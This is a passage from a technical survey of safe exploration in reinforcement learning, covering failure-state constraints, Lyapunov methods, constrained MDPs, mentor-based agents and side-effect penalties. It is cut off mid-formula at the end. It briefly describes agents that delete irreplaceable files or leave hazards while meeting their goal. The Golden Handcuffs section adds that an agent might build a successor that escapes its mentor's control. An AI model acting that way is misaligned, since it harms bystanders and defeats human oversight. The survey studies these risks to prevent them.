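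The learned backup policy was worse at reducing humming. Rewards fell lower during its returns, so the safety function rejected actions earlier and the agent explored a smaller area. A weak backup policy therefore made the agent more cautious without making it less safe, which is a good property. But the approach still depended on a teacher who avoided dangerous states. Hans and colleagues had pointed out the same dependence in apprenticeship learning, an earlier method that learns from demonstrations.

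They concluded that, given a safety function and a backup policy, safe exploration is "essentially solved". This is fair as a conditional claim, because an agent that can tell which actions are safe and can always get back to safety has only details left to work out. But obtaining those two components is most of the original problem, and in the experiments people supplied a safe starting state, a reward that reflected humming, a suitable value of τ, and either a safe controller or a safe teacher.

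A threshold on the reward also lets high power output offset danger. With τ at −1, a humming level of 9 counts as fatal at half fuel, where the reward is −2.17, but not at a fuel level of 0.9, where the extra power raises the reward to +0.13. If that much humming cracks the chamber at either fuel level, the threshold misses the second case. Raising τ to 0.2 would catch both cases, but it would also classify quiet running at a fuel level of 0.2 as fatal, because the reward there is only 0.16.

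This approach would have missed overflows in Geibel and Wysotzki's tank, because no threshold on the reward would have marked them as fatal. The fatal label is based on the reward, so any error in the reward carries over to it, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki listed their failure states separately.

### Actions that can only lower the energy

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the agent's available actions beforehand so that none could do serious harm. Some designers could then avoid judging each action during learning. Perkins and Barto used Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles down. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number that falls as the system moves, as kinetic energy does when a ball rolls to a halt on a flat floor.

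Suppose every available action either takes the system into a target set T or lowers the function L by at least a fixed amount Δ. Then from any state s the system reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. If L starts at 2 and Δ is 0.1, that takes at most 20 steps. Until the system reaches T, L never rises above its starting value, so the system also stays inside a known region. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among these actions, so the guarantee covers an agent that is exploring at random or has learned nothing yet.

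Perkins and Barto tried this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging and balance upright. Its motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth. The pendulum's mechanical energy was 0 when it hung still and 2 when it stood upright and still. L was defined as 2 minus the energy, so every permitted action had to add energy. The most restricted agent could choose only between a stronger and a weaker push, both of which always added energy. Once the energy reached 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum coasted to the top. Its energy therefore never exceeded 2, which they regarded as a safety constraint because a pendulum with too much energy might damage equipment or move dangerously fast.

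The table compares this agent with the one that had the least built-in knowledge. Each test ended after 900 seconds if the pendulum had not reached the goal.

| Time to reach the goal in tests | Energy-raising actions only | Least built-in knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average, first 10 tests | 25.4 s | 584 s |
| Longest test | 35.2 s | Ran out of time |
| Average, last 1,000 tests | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |

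The restriction made the agent far more reliable at the start but about 12% slower at the end. The fastest way to swing up is to push briefly against the motion, so that the pendulum turns round sooner and spends more time moving fast. The restricted agent could not do this because it temporarily takes energy out. A third agent had the energy-raising actions as well as constant pushes in either direction, and some of its tests also ran out of time. The guarantee therefore came from removing the other actions, not just from making the energy-raising ones available.

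The same trade-off appeared with a simulated three-joint robot arm. The restricted agent's worst test total was 2,412 units of combined error and effort, compared with 244,510 for the unrestricted agent. By the end of learning, however, the unrestricted agent had the lower average, at 284 compared with 320.

Perkins and Barto proved a weaker guarantee for systems with random disturbances. If L has an upper limit and there is always some minimum chance of lowering it by Δ, the system eventually reaches T with probability 1. They also simulated a pendulum that random jolts could knock over at any moment, so no controller could keep it upright forever. If falling counted as fatal, every state of that pendulum would be supercritical, and the turbine method could not start. Even in its worst test, the agent with energy-based actions kept the pendulum near upright for more than a third of the time,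 while the agent without them never had it upright in some tests.

All this requires the designer to find a suitable function, which Perkins and Barto acknowledged is difficult when nobody knows the system's dynamics beforehand. In their examples they knew the equations of motion exactly, and they pointed out that in such cases the agent can learn in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. The guarantee was therefore easiest to obtain for systems where learning was least dangerous. Perkins and Barto suggested looking for a single function that works for a class of similar systems, so that an agent could safely learn which system it had been given.

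### Limits set by law and by staff hours

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) later applied the idea to constrained MDPs, in which the designer limits expected costs. Eitan Altman had set out the general theory of constrained MDPs in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, gives short delays, few losses and high throughput as examples of aims that one controller may have to balance.

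Altman's approach optimises how often the controller takes each action in each state. Expected costs are proportional to these frequencies, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the best ones. For the robot with two routes, it would directly find the mixture that takes Fast in 17% of runs, which Geibel and Wysotzki's search over weights could not. The mathematics is the same whether a cost counts lost data packets or injuries, so someone has to decide what to count and how much of it is acceptable.

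*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010), describes a system that IBM researchers and staff of New York State's tax department built to recommend what to do about each person or business with unpaid taxes. It can suggest a letter, a phone call, a visit, a warrant (a legal claim on the debtor's assets), a levy (which takes money from a bank account, for example) or no action. The reward is the money collected. About 200 features describe each taxpayer, including past payments and earlier collection steps.

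The system must work within resource limits and about 300 legal and business rules that the department's staff wrote by hand. In one example, the call centre had 225 staff hours a day. A phone call takes 0.14 hours on average, so the centre could make about 1,600 calls a day if it did nothing else. Particular actions also had daily caps, such as 5,000 warrants. One of the rules forbids a levy unless the state already has a valid warrant against the taxpayer, and another forbids sending a letter to an address known to be invalid.

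A rule removes an action from the choices for a particular taxpayer, however much money it might bring in, while a resource limit applies to all taxpayers together, so the system has to decide where an hour of staff time will earn most. In Altman's formulation, a limit usually applies to a total accumulated over the whole process. Abe and colleagues instead reapplied the limits at every round of the calculation, because an office cannot make up for 300 hours of work today by doing less next month.

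Planning ahead still matters under these rules, because a warrant brings in no money by itself but makes a later levy possible. In one group of taxpayers who had collectible money or assets but no warrant against them yet, the system recommended warrants for 5,103 and no action for 152.

The system went live in December 2009. Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, report that revenue from overdue taxes rose by $83 million, or 8%, in the following year, while the department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies. Revenue normally grew by 2% to 4% a year, so they credited the system with $40 million to $50 million of the increase. They compared years rather than running a controlled trial, but the drop in warrants and levies makes it hard to attribute the gain to harsher collection.

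García and Fernández include this work in their survey of safe reinforcement learning, although it involves no physical danger. The first drawback they name for constraint-based methods is the choice of threshold, since a poor one permits too much or too little. This was less of a problem for New York, whose limits came from staff rosters, existing law and the department's own policies. The system also learned from past records, so it did not have to try illegal levies on real people to learn to avoid them. Where no rule applied, however, its recommendations depended only on the money an action was expected to bring in and the resources it would use, so a hardship had no effect unless someone had written it into a rule or the reward.

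All of these methods require someone to describe danger, or a way of avoiding it, before the controller starts. The table shows what each designer had to supply, including the list of failure states for Geibel and Wysotzki's method.

| Method | What the designer must supply | What happens if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the probability of failure (Geibel and Wysotzki) | A list of failure states and a maximum probability | A state left off the list adds nothing to the measured risk |
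| Reward threshold (Hans and colleagues) | A value of τ and a reward that falls when damage occurs | No transition counts as fatal, so the agent treats every state as safe |
| Return to safety (Hans and colleagues) | A safe backup controller, or safe demonstrations to learn one from | The agent has no reliable way back from an unknown state and cannot estimate which actions are safe |
| Lyapunov design (Perkins and Barto) | An energy-like function and actions that always lower it | The agent may still learn the task, but nothing guarantees its behaviour on the way |
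| Constrained MDP (Altman; Abe and colleagues) | Costs with limits, and rules that forbid particular actions | The controller takes any action that increases the return, whatever harm it does |

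## Avoiding dangers that nobody has listed

An agent that explores at random discovers a bad state only by entering it. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández tried Geibel and Wysotzki's method on a simulated helicopter, and it needed about 3,000 episodes, with repeated crashes, to learn a usable estimate of risk. In a business simulator, where failure meant bankruptcy, the method never learned such an estimate because too few of the simulated companies went bankrupt.

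An agent needs some other sign of a danger it has never met in order to avoid it, and the available signs depend on what the designers do not know. The engineers at the chemical plant may know that high pressure is dangerous but not which valve settings cause it. They may not know how the plant responds to a setting, and so whether they could undo it. Or they may not know that a by-product is corroding the seals, in which case nobody is measuring corrosion. Corrosion would then be an unknown failure mode, a kind of failure that nobody described before it happened. High pressure at an untested valve setting is a much easier problem, because the engineers already know about that kind of failure and only need to find which settings cause it.

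### A known hazard in an unknown place

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, assumed that the designer knows what to measure but not where the readings will be bad. Each state has a safety feature, a number that the agent can measure with some error, and the designer sets a threshold h below which it must not fall. The designer also supplies a limit c on how quickly the feature can change from place to place. If the agent is confident that the feature at a state s′ is at least l(s′), it can classify another state s as safe without going there, provided that

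l(s′) − c·d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d(s, s′) is the distance between the two states. Suppose that h is 0, l(s′) is 3 and the feature changes by at most 1 per metre. Every state within 3 metres is then safe. But if the feature can really fall by 2 per metre, its value 3 metres away could be −3. Hans and colleagues' turbine agent extrapolated without any such limit. The limit makes a proof possible, but it excludes sudden failures such as a bursting seal.

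The agent enters a state only if the state meets the threshold and the agent can get there and back through states it has already classified as safe. SafeMDP, the algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, repeatedly measures the most uncertain state among those that could enlarge the safe region. They proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never falls below the threshold and eventually finds all the states it can safely reach, to within a set accuracy. The proof assumes that the agent starts somewhere safe and knows exactly where each action will take it.

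They tested the algorithm on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. Their simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the threshold at 25° to leave a margin. The map contained a hill that was too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

| What the rover took into account | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Slope threshold and a way back (SafeMDP) | It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
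| Slope threshold only | It soon got stuck |
| A way back only | It crossed the rim of the crater and eventually tried an unsafe move |
| Neither (random exploration) | It tried an unsafe move after some exploration |

The threshold limits only climbing, so it did not keep the rover out of the crater. Requiring a way back did not help by itself either, because the rover's movement model treated the ground as flat and every square seemed to have a way out. Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires and tuned the terrain model, so this result shows the method can work but does not test the guarantee.

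The rover's designers still knew that steep slopes were the danger. On level ground covered in loose sand, the safety feature would indicate a high level of safety even as the wheels sank. A designer could measure softness and treat it the same way, but only after recognizing sand as a danger.

### Danger as losing the way home

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows how its actions move it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, did not make that assumption. They criticised standard exploration methods, which favour rarely visited states and whose proofs of efficient learning assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, so the agent can undo any mistake. A helicopter can't recover from a crash, so its environment is not ergodic and the proofs do not apply. Moldovan and Abbeel instead required the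 agent to explore only in ways that are likely to leave it able to return.

The agent starts in a home state s₀. It also has a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs that it might be in. It follows an outbound policy until some recall time T, for example when fuel runs low, and then switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent reaches s₀ after the recall at T) ≥ δ

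The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. With δ = 0.98, the agent accepts a 2% chance of not getting home.

The same return policy has to work in every MDP the agent considers possible. Suppose the only way back is either the upper path or the lower one, with equal probability, and the wrong choice is fatal. A way back exists in both cases, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

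Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that the agent can't simply plan with the average of the possible MDPs. If a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, then in the average MDP it opens on half of all attempts. An agent planning with that average would expect a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten attempts, but it actually has a 50% chance of never getting through. They made a similar criticism of the turbine method of Hans and colleagues, which judges safety from its best estimate of the dynamics and ignores how uncertain that estimate is.

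Their most important counter-example to defining safety by a set of safe states is a small MDP in which two policies take the same action in the same state, but one gets home with probability 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. Similarly, if a rope bridge has a 10% chance of breaking at each crossing, one round trip succeeds with probability 0.9² = 0.81, which is acceptable at δ = 0.8, but ten round trips succeed with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Whether the bridge is safe at this level depends on how often the policy uses it, so a list of failure states must either forbid the single trip or permit all ten. With known dynamics, the problem disappears if the designer tolerates no risk, as in Hans and colleagues' classification, but then the agent can never cross the bridge.

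Finding safe policies is hard even for a computer that has the full belief. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Their proof starts from a standard logic problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a long formula true. Each assignment becomes one possible world in the agent's belief, and the agent has a way home in at least one of these worlds exactly when the formula can be made true.

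They therefore replaced the problem with a stricter one that is much easier to compute. It uses the average of the possible MDPs after all, but subtracts a penalty from every action whose effects are uncertain. The calculation has two steps:

1. Find the return policy with the best penalised chance of getting home from each state. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. Find the outbound policy that promises to learn the most while keeping the penalised chance of getting home at δ or above. This is a constrained MDP of the kind that Altman described.

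Any outbound policy that passes the method's test is δ-safe, but the method also rejects some safe policies. In one grid example, it counted a 20% chance that a move would leave the way back blocked as 40%. After every step, the agent updates its belief and plans again, with its current position as the new home. The safety level therefore applies to each plan, not to the exploration as a whole.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could descend slopes of 45° but climb only 5°. The table gives the results after 15,000 steps. Information gained is the fall in entropy, a measure of the rover's remaining uncertainty about the terrain.

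| Safety level δ | Information gained | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average MDP and no penalty did equally badly, even at a nominal level of 0.98. Safety helped learning here because a stuck rover learns very little more. Among the safe rovers, however, the one that took the most risk (δ = 0.70) learned by far the most, and a space agency would be very unlikely to accept that level for a real rover.

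Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, also apply the word "ergodic" to rewards. Rewards are ergodic if the average over many separate runs equals the average over time in one long run. Their example is a delivery robot that earns about 89 points per trip if it goes straight through a crowd, where someone destroys it on 1% of trips, and 80 points if it takes a detour. The direct route has the higher average per trip, but a robot that always takes it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500, and a destroyed robot earns nothing. An absorbing failure state can therefore make an average over runs misleading for the owner of a single robot, as well as preventing the robot from returning to earlier states.

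Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return home is narrow. A helicopter that smashes through a greenhouse and lands where it took off satisfies this definition. They noted that their framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined set of states and actions, so a designer could protect the greenhouse by excluding damage to it from that set. A designer could also make the greenhouse's condition part of the home state, so that an agent that broke it could never fully return, although this raises the wider problem of irreversible changes to the surroundings. Either method can account for the damage, but only if someone has anticipated it.

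### Unfamiliarity as a warning

Even if nobody has thought of a hazard, an agent may be able to detect that its situation is unlike any it has met before. García and Fernández built an algorithm called PI-SRL on this idea. Their agent has a memory of cases, each consisting of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. When it reaches a new state s, it calculates the straight-line distance to each remembered state sᵢ:

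d(s, sᵢ) = √(Σⱼ (sⱼ − sᵢⱼ)²)

where j runs over the measurements that make up a state. If the nearest remembered state is within a distance θ, the new state is known and its risk is 0. Otherwise it is unknown and its risk is 1. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between successive states under an existing controller.

That controller is safe but mediocre, and the agent begins by copying it. The agent then explores by adding random noise to the remembered actions. The size of the noise, σ, is the risk parameter. If the noise takes the agent into an unknown state, the controller takes over until the agent is back in a known state. The agent updates its memory only after episodes that score within 5% of the best so far, so a crash doesn't usually corrupt what it has learned.

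Risk in this sense can be defined without a list of failure states or any experience of failure. García and Fernández instead assume that every failure state is in the unknown part of the state space, that nearby states require similar actions, and that similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

In one of their four tests, a car had to drive around an obstacle into a garage. The table gives averages over ten runs of 500 attempts.

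| Noise σ | Collisions | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | No better than the copied controller |
| 0.0009 | None | Slightly better |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | The best, with a total reward of 3,053 |
| 0.9 | Many more | Worse than at 0.09 |

The best total is about 29% higher than the original controller would have earned in 500 attempts. The agent achieved it by finding a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle, but it collided in roughly one attempt in six. García and Fernández accepted that no method can avoid every accident while it improves on its teacher. They recommended starting with a very small σ and raising it until the policy was good enough or the damage was too great. The person adjusting σ therefore needed a definition of damage, although the agent calculated its risk without one.

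The other tests gave the idea more support. In the helicopter and business simulations, intermediate noise levels improved on the copied controller without any failures. In a task that required balancing a pole on a cart, one high-risk setting produced 126 failures in the first 4,000 attempts and only 117 in the next 8,000, because better balancing also kept the pole further from falling. Parking was harder because the better route lay closer to danger. The distance measure is the same in both tasks and does not show which direction is dangerous.

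García and Fernández also ran a test in which the method failed. They tripled the random error in the car's steering after the agent had finished copying its controller, and set σ to 0 so that the agent added no noise of its own. A policy that had never crashed now hit the wall repeatedly, because the remembered actions were safe only for the steering on which the agent had learned them. They also warned that if θ is too large, the method counts dangerous states as known, and that if known states border directly on failure states, the agent has no room to explore.

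The distance formula also causes problems. The car's state consists of two positions in metres and an angle in radians, and the formula treats a metre and a radian as equal. It also counts points on opposite sides of a thin wall as close together. The most serious problem is that it can compare only what the sensors record. If nobody measures corrosion, a plant whose seals are about to fail can be at distance zero from a state that the agent has stored as safe.

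### Why a thorough learner ruins itself

An agent that avoids unfamiliar states may miss something excellent among them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that no agent, however clever, can meet a natural standard of thorough exploration and still avoid disaster.

The class of environments is very broad and includes any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The rules may change over time, the agent may see only part of what is happening, and the environment never resets. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its position at the time. This standard is weak because it depends on where the agent has ended up, so an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing as well as any agent could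 from there.

Cohen and colleagues showed that such an agent must try everything. Take any course of action that a program could specify, of any length, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The agent will carry out that course of action from that situation infinitely often. The argument goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the agent tries some course of action only ten times and then gives up.
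2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that an eleventh attempt brings the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both, so it also gives up in the second environment and misses the reward.
4. It is therefore not optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in all of them.

If one of these courses of action has at least a 5% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is below 1%, and with endless attempts it falls to zero. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Under the theorem, any event, including destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. The main assumption is that the real environment never offers an endless supply of near-maximal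 reward, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The best-known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

The theorem concerns the unlimited long run and agents with a guarantee in every computable environment. Practical systems have no such guarantee, so the theorem does not mean that every learning agent will destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, may stop exploring. In their example, a familiar action always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 until some unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. After a failed attempt at step 100, the value of trying once more is at most about 0.455, so the agent reasonably stays with 0.5. It may miss the higher reward as a result, but it does not have to try everything.

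"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" describes how one of its three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. The paper proves that an agent exploring on its own faces the same choice. It must either try actions that might destroy it or accept that it may never find the best ones. The paper concludes that safe exploration needs a goal other than eventually acting optimally.

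### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn by doing so. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. The mentor does not have to be an expert. In a simple simulation where the mentor was weak and some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents.

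A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues preferred this arrangement if the mentor can recognise danger as it arises, because it interferes less. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. A mentor who acts for the agent can therefore protect it from an unknown failure mode that a mentor with a veto would allow.

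*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for outside help with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. However intelligent the agent is, it can't guarantee the right choice by itself, but it can by asking a single question of someone who knows.

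In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent may ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do there. It asks when its situation is unlike any it has met, and it applies old answers to similar states, though these answers become less reliable as the states differ more. This is close to García and Fernández's rule and depends on a similar assumption about nearby states. Plaut and colleagues added a proof that, over T steps, both the agent's regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T, so the average regret and the rate of asking fall towards zero. Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. The result holds even when some mistakes are irreversible and the agent never sees the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states.

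Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state, so an agent that has wrecked its car has no regret if no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who might never have crashed, so the wreck can count as regret. However, this standard includes the mentor's own crashes, so an agent that exactly copies a reckless driver also has no regret.

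The guarantee weakens quickly as the state space gains dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). If n is 1, reducing the bound on average regret by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many steps. With the 12 dimensions of García and Fernández's helicopter, it takes 10²⁶ times as many. Real problems may be much easier than the worst case the bound covers, but this kind of proof offers little reassurance about any particular helicopter.

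### Golden handcuffs

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' model needs a measure of similarity. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces this measure with an imagined loss. Its agent resembles AIXI and considers every computable environment, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes that it could receive a reward of −L, for some large L that the designer chooses. After a long period of good rewards, a new scheme could improve on them only slightly and, as far as the agent knows, might lead to −L.

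The agent keeps a running prediction of its future reward, scaled so that perfect rewards forever are worth 1. If it thinks there is a probability p that it will receive −L forever from now on, its prediction is at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

When the prediction falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger this. The agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn from strategies it would not have tried.

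Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids novelty because of the same kind of imaginary environment that ruined Cohen and colleagues' thorough learner, which had to keep acting because its next attempt might lead to heaven. For any event that has never happened, some possible environment matches all the agent's experience so far but becomes a hell once the event occurs, giving the agent −L forever. If the event has a short description, so does the environment, and the agent gives it substantial weight.

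They turned this into a guarantee. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent's own planning never triggers E before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to list E or even think of it, because the guarantee covers every sufficiently simple event at once. No other method discussed so far offers this for unknown failure modes.

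This protection applies only to events that the agent's own action completes, such as sending a forbidden sequence of commands. If the event becomes visible only afterwards, for instance when an alarm reports a burst pipe, the theorem ensures only that a mentor takes over at the next step, after the pipe has burst.

Each additional bit of description doubles the required L. If K(E) + C is 20 bits, L must be about a million. At 50 bits, roughly the size of six letters in an ordinary text file, L must be about 10¹⁵. A harm that takes a paragraph to describe, or that only a trained observer could recognise, would need an L far above any reasonable setting.

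A large L also weakens the performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the number of steps in the first T on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any small positive ε. If the count were exactly T^(2/3), it would be 1% of the first million steps and 0.1% of the first billion. But the full bound contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). With L = 999, this term alone exceeds the largest possible shortfall until T reaches about 2 × 10²⁰, so the bound gives no information before then. The agent could do much better in practice, but when L is large enough to give much protection, the theorem guarantees good performance only after an immense time.

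The "vanishing frequency" of mentor control also takes many steps to become small. With γ = 0.9, the schedule in the proof puts mentors in charge about 56% of the time around step 1,000, 19% around step one million and 3% around step one billion. These figures exclude handovers for safety. The expected number of such handovers is finite, but its upper bound grows in proportion to L.

Like asymptotic optimality, Ebtekar and Cohen's performance measure compares the agent with its mentors from the agent's current state, so it leaves out any harm done in getting there. Protection against ruin must therefore come from the safety guarantee, which depends on the mentors. Once a mentor has triggered a disaster, that disaster is no longer unprecedented. The mentors must also be safe in situations the agent has created, which is much harder than being safe on their own. A good pilot who never stalls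 an aircraft may still be unable to rescue one that is already falling. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledged this and called for research on whether mentors can meet the requirement.

No computer can run the agent exactly, because its predictions cover all computable environments. An earlier variant uses predictions that a computer can calculate, but it is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen reported no experiments, but they hoped that neural networks, which also seem to favor simple explanations, might provide a usable approximation. The proof would not automatically apply to such a network. If the network gave no weight to the environment in which a new event leads to disaster, its predictions would not lead the agent to avoid that event.

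The agent also can't tell a good surprise from a bad one, so it may hand control to a mentor when it is about to do something better than any mentor could. It might also build a successor that lacks the imagined loss. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the successor.

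## Damage outside the task

The failure states described so far mostly involve damage to the machine under control, such as an exploded plant, a cracked turbine or a crashed helicopter. But an agent can finish its task undamaged and still do harm, like a helicopter that smashes through a greenhouse on its way home. The broken greenhouse is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and that people mind. Researchers in automated planning raised this problem in 1994, the year Heger proposed his worst-case criterion.

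### A steamroller on the highway

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, gave two examples of agents that cause damage while achieving exactly the goal they were given. A construction robot ordered to fill a pothole fills it but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

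These agents plan instead of learning. A planner is given a description of the world, a list of actions and their effects, and a goal, and it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the description is complete and correct, that every action has a predictable effect, and that only the agent changes the world. They considered giving the agent a utility function that ranks all outcomes, but it would then have to find the best plan rather than any acceptable one, and in the worst case it would have to examine every plan. They used two kinds of constraint instead.

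The first, dont-disturb(C), forbids the agent to make a condition C false at any point. If W₀ is the starting world and Wⱼ is the world after the j-th action, a plan satisfies the constraint when, for every j and every object that C can refer to,

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

For the disk, C could be "this file is on tape or it still exists", so the agent may delete a file only after copying it to tape. The constraint covers only damage the agent causes. If a constraint protects the privacy of someone's files and one of them was already public at the start, the agent does not have to hide that file. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so no set of them can be contradictory.

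The second constraint, restore(C), applies only to the world Wₙ at the end of the plan, and it gives way to the goal:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, or the goal requires C to be false

An agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. It refuses an order that it can carry out only by breaking a dont-disturb constraint, but it still carries out an order if it has no way to clean up afterwards.

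Before adding an action to the plan, the planner works out when each effect of the action would break a dont-disturb constraint. If it finds a possible conflict, it has four repairs:

- Disavow: add the action anyway, because its effect was already true at the start.
- Confront: if the action does damage only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false. A robot arm that hits a lamp only when extended can retract first.
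- Evade: make another part of the constraint true, so that the effect no longer breaks it.
- Refuse: reject the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the planner considers deleting a paper that is not on tape. It can't disavow the effect, because the paper exists, and it can't confront it, because deletion always removes the file. It must either evade the effect, by copying the paper to tape, or refuse. The check takes little computation, since the amount grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

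For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan and then adds clean-up goals, dropping any that it can't achieve. Because it ignores tidiness when choosing between actions that would reach the goal, it may pick one that leaves a permanent mess even when another would not. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they studied. They thought this was because most actions in kitchens and software can be undone.

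A person still has to write down what the agent must not disturb. A rule about files protects only files, but it covers every file on the disk, including ones nobody remembers, which is a considerable advantage over listing individual states.

Weld and Etzioni left several questions open. One was how many eggs an agent should break to make an omelette. Requiring it to break as few as possible might force it to compare every plan. They also asked whether an agent should stop people from harming themselves or clean up after them. Such an agent would not know what people were trying to do, so it might tidy up while someone was still working, and they guessed that users would find it extremely annoying. They thought the most important question was how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that only the agent changes the world.

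### Could failure states have covered this?

A room with ten objects, each either intact or broken, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and 1,023 of them include some damage. With 20 objects, there are more than a million damaged arrangements. Listing them all would be impractical, but the rule "at least one object is broken" defines the same set. Geibel and Wysotzki used this kind of rule for their tank, defining failure by a permitted range for the level. A good notation can therefore remove the practical difficulty of having so many states.

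The rule works only if the state has a variable for each object, and a designer who has not thought about the lamp will not include a variable for it. As with crashes and leaks, the rule treats all 1,023 damaged arrangements as equally bad, so an agent that has broken one object has no reason to spare the other nine.

Blame is harder to represent. The room is in the same state whether the agent broke the vase, a cat broke it, or it was already broken when the agent arrived. If that state counts as a failure, an agent that arrives to find a broken vase has a risk of 1 whatever it does, and an agent in a house with a cat can lower its risk by locking the cat up. If the state does not count as a failure, the agent can break the vase itself without raising its risk.

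An MDP can represent the difference if the designer puts the relevant history into the state. A variable for "broken by the agent" handles direct collisions. But if the agent leaves a door open and the cat comes in, someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise, which requires a baseline world to compare with the actual one. In a world without chance, the designer could simulate a second copy of the room in which the agent does nothing, and treat the two copies as one state. A failure is then any pair in which an object is broken only in the agent's copy. With ten objects, each either broken or intact, there are 1,024², or about a million, pairs.

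The mathematics that Geibel and Wysotzki used in 2005 could have expressed this kind of side effect, but only after someone had chosen the objects and the baseline. Their experiments used a tank, and those of Hans and colleagues used a turbine. Neither setup contained anything else to damage, so the question did not come up. Weld and Etzioni's definitions already include a baseline, the starting world W₀, which is a reasonable choice as long as the agent is the only cause of change.

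### Measuring lost options

Later researchers looked for a measure of damage that would not need a list of objects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argued that constraints are too rigid for this purpose. A rule against making the starting state unreachable, in the spirit of the ergodic environments in which every mistake can be undone, would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it. They subtracted a penalty from the reward instead:

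r − β·d(s; s′)

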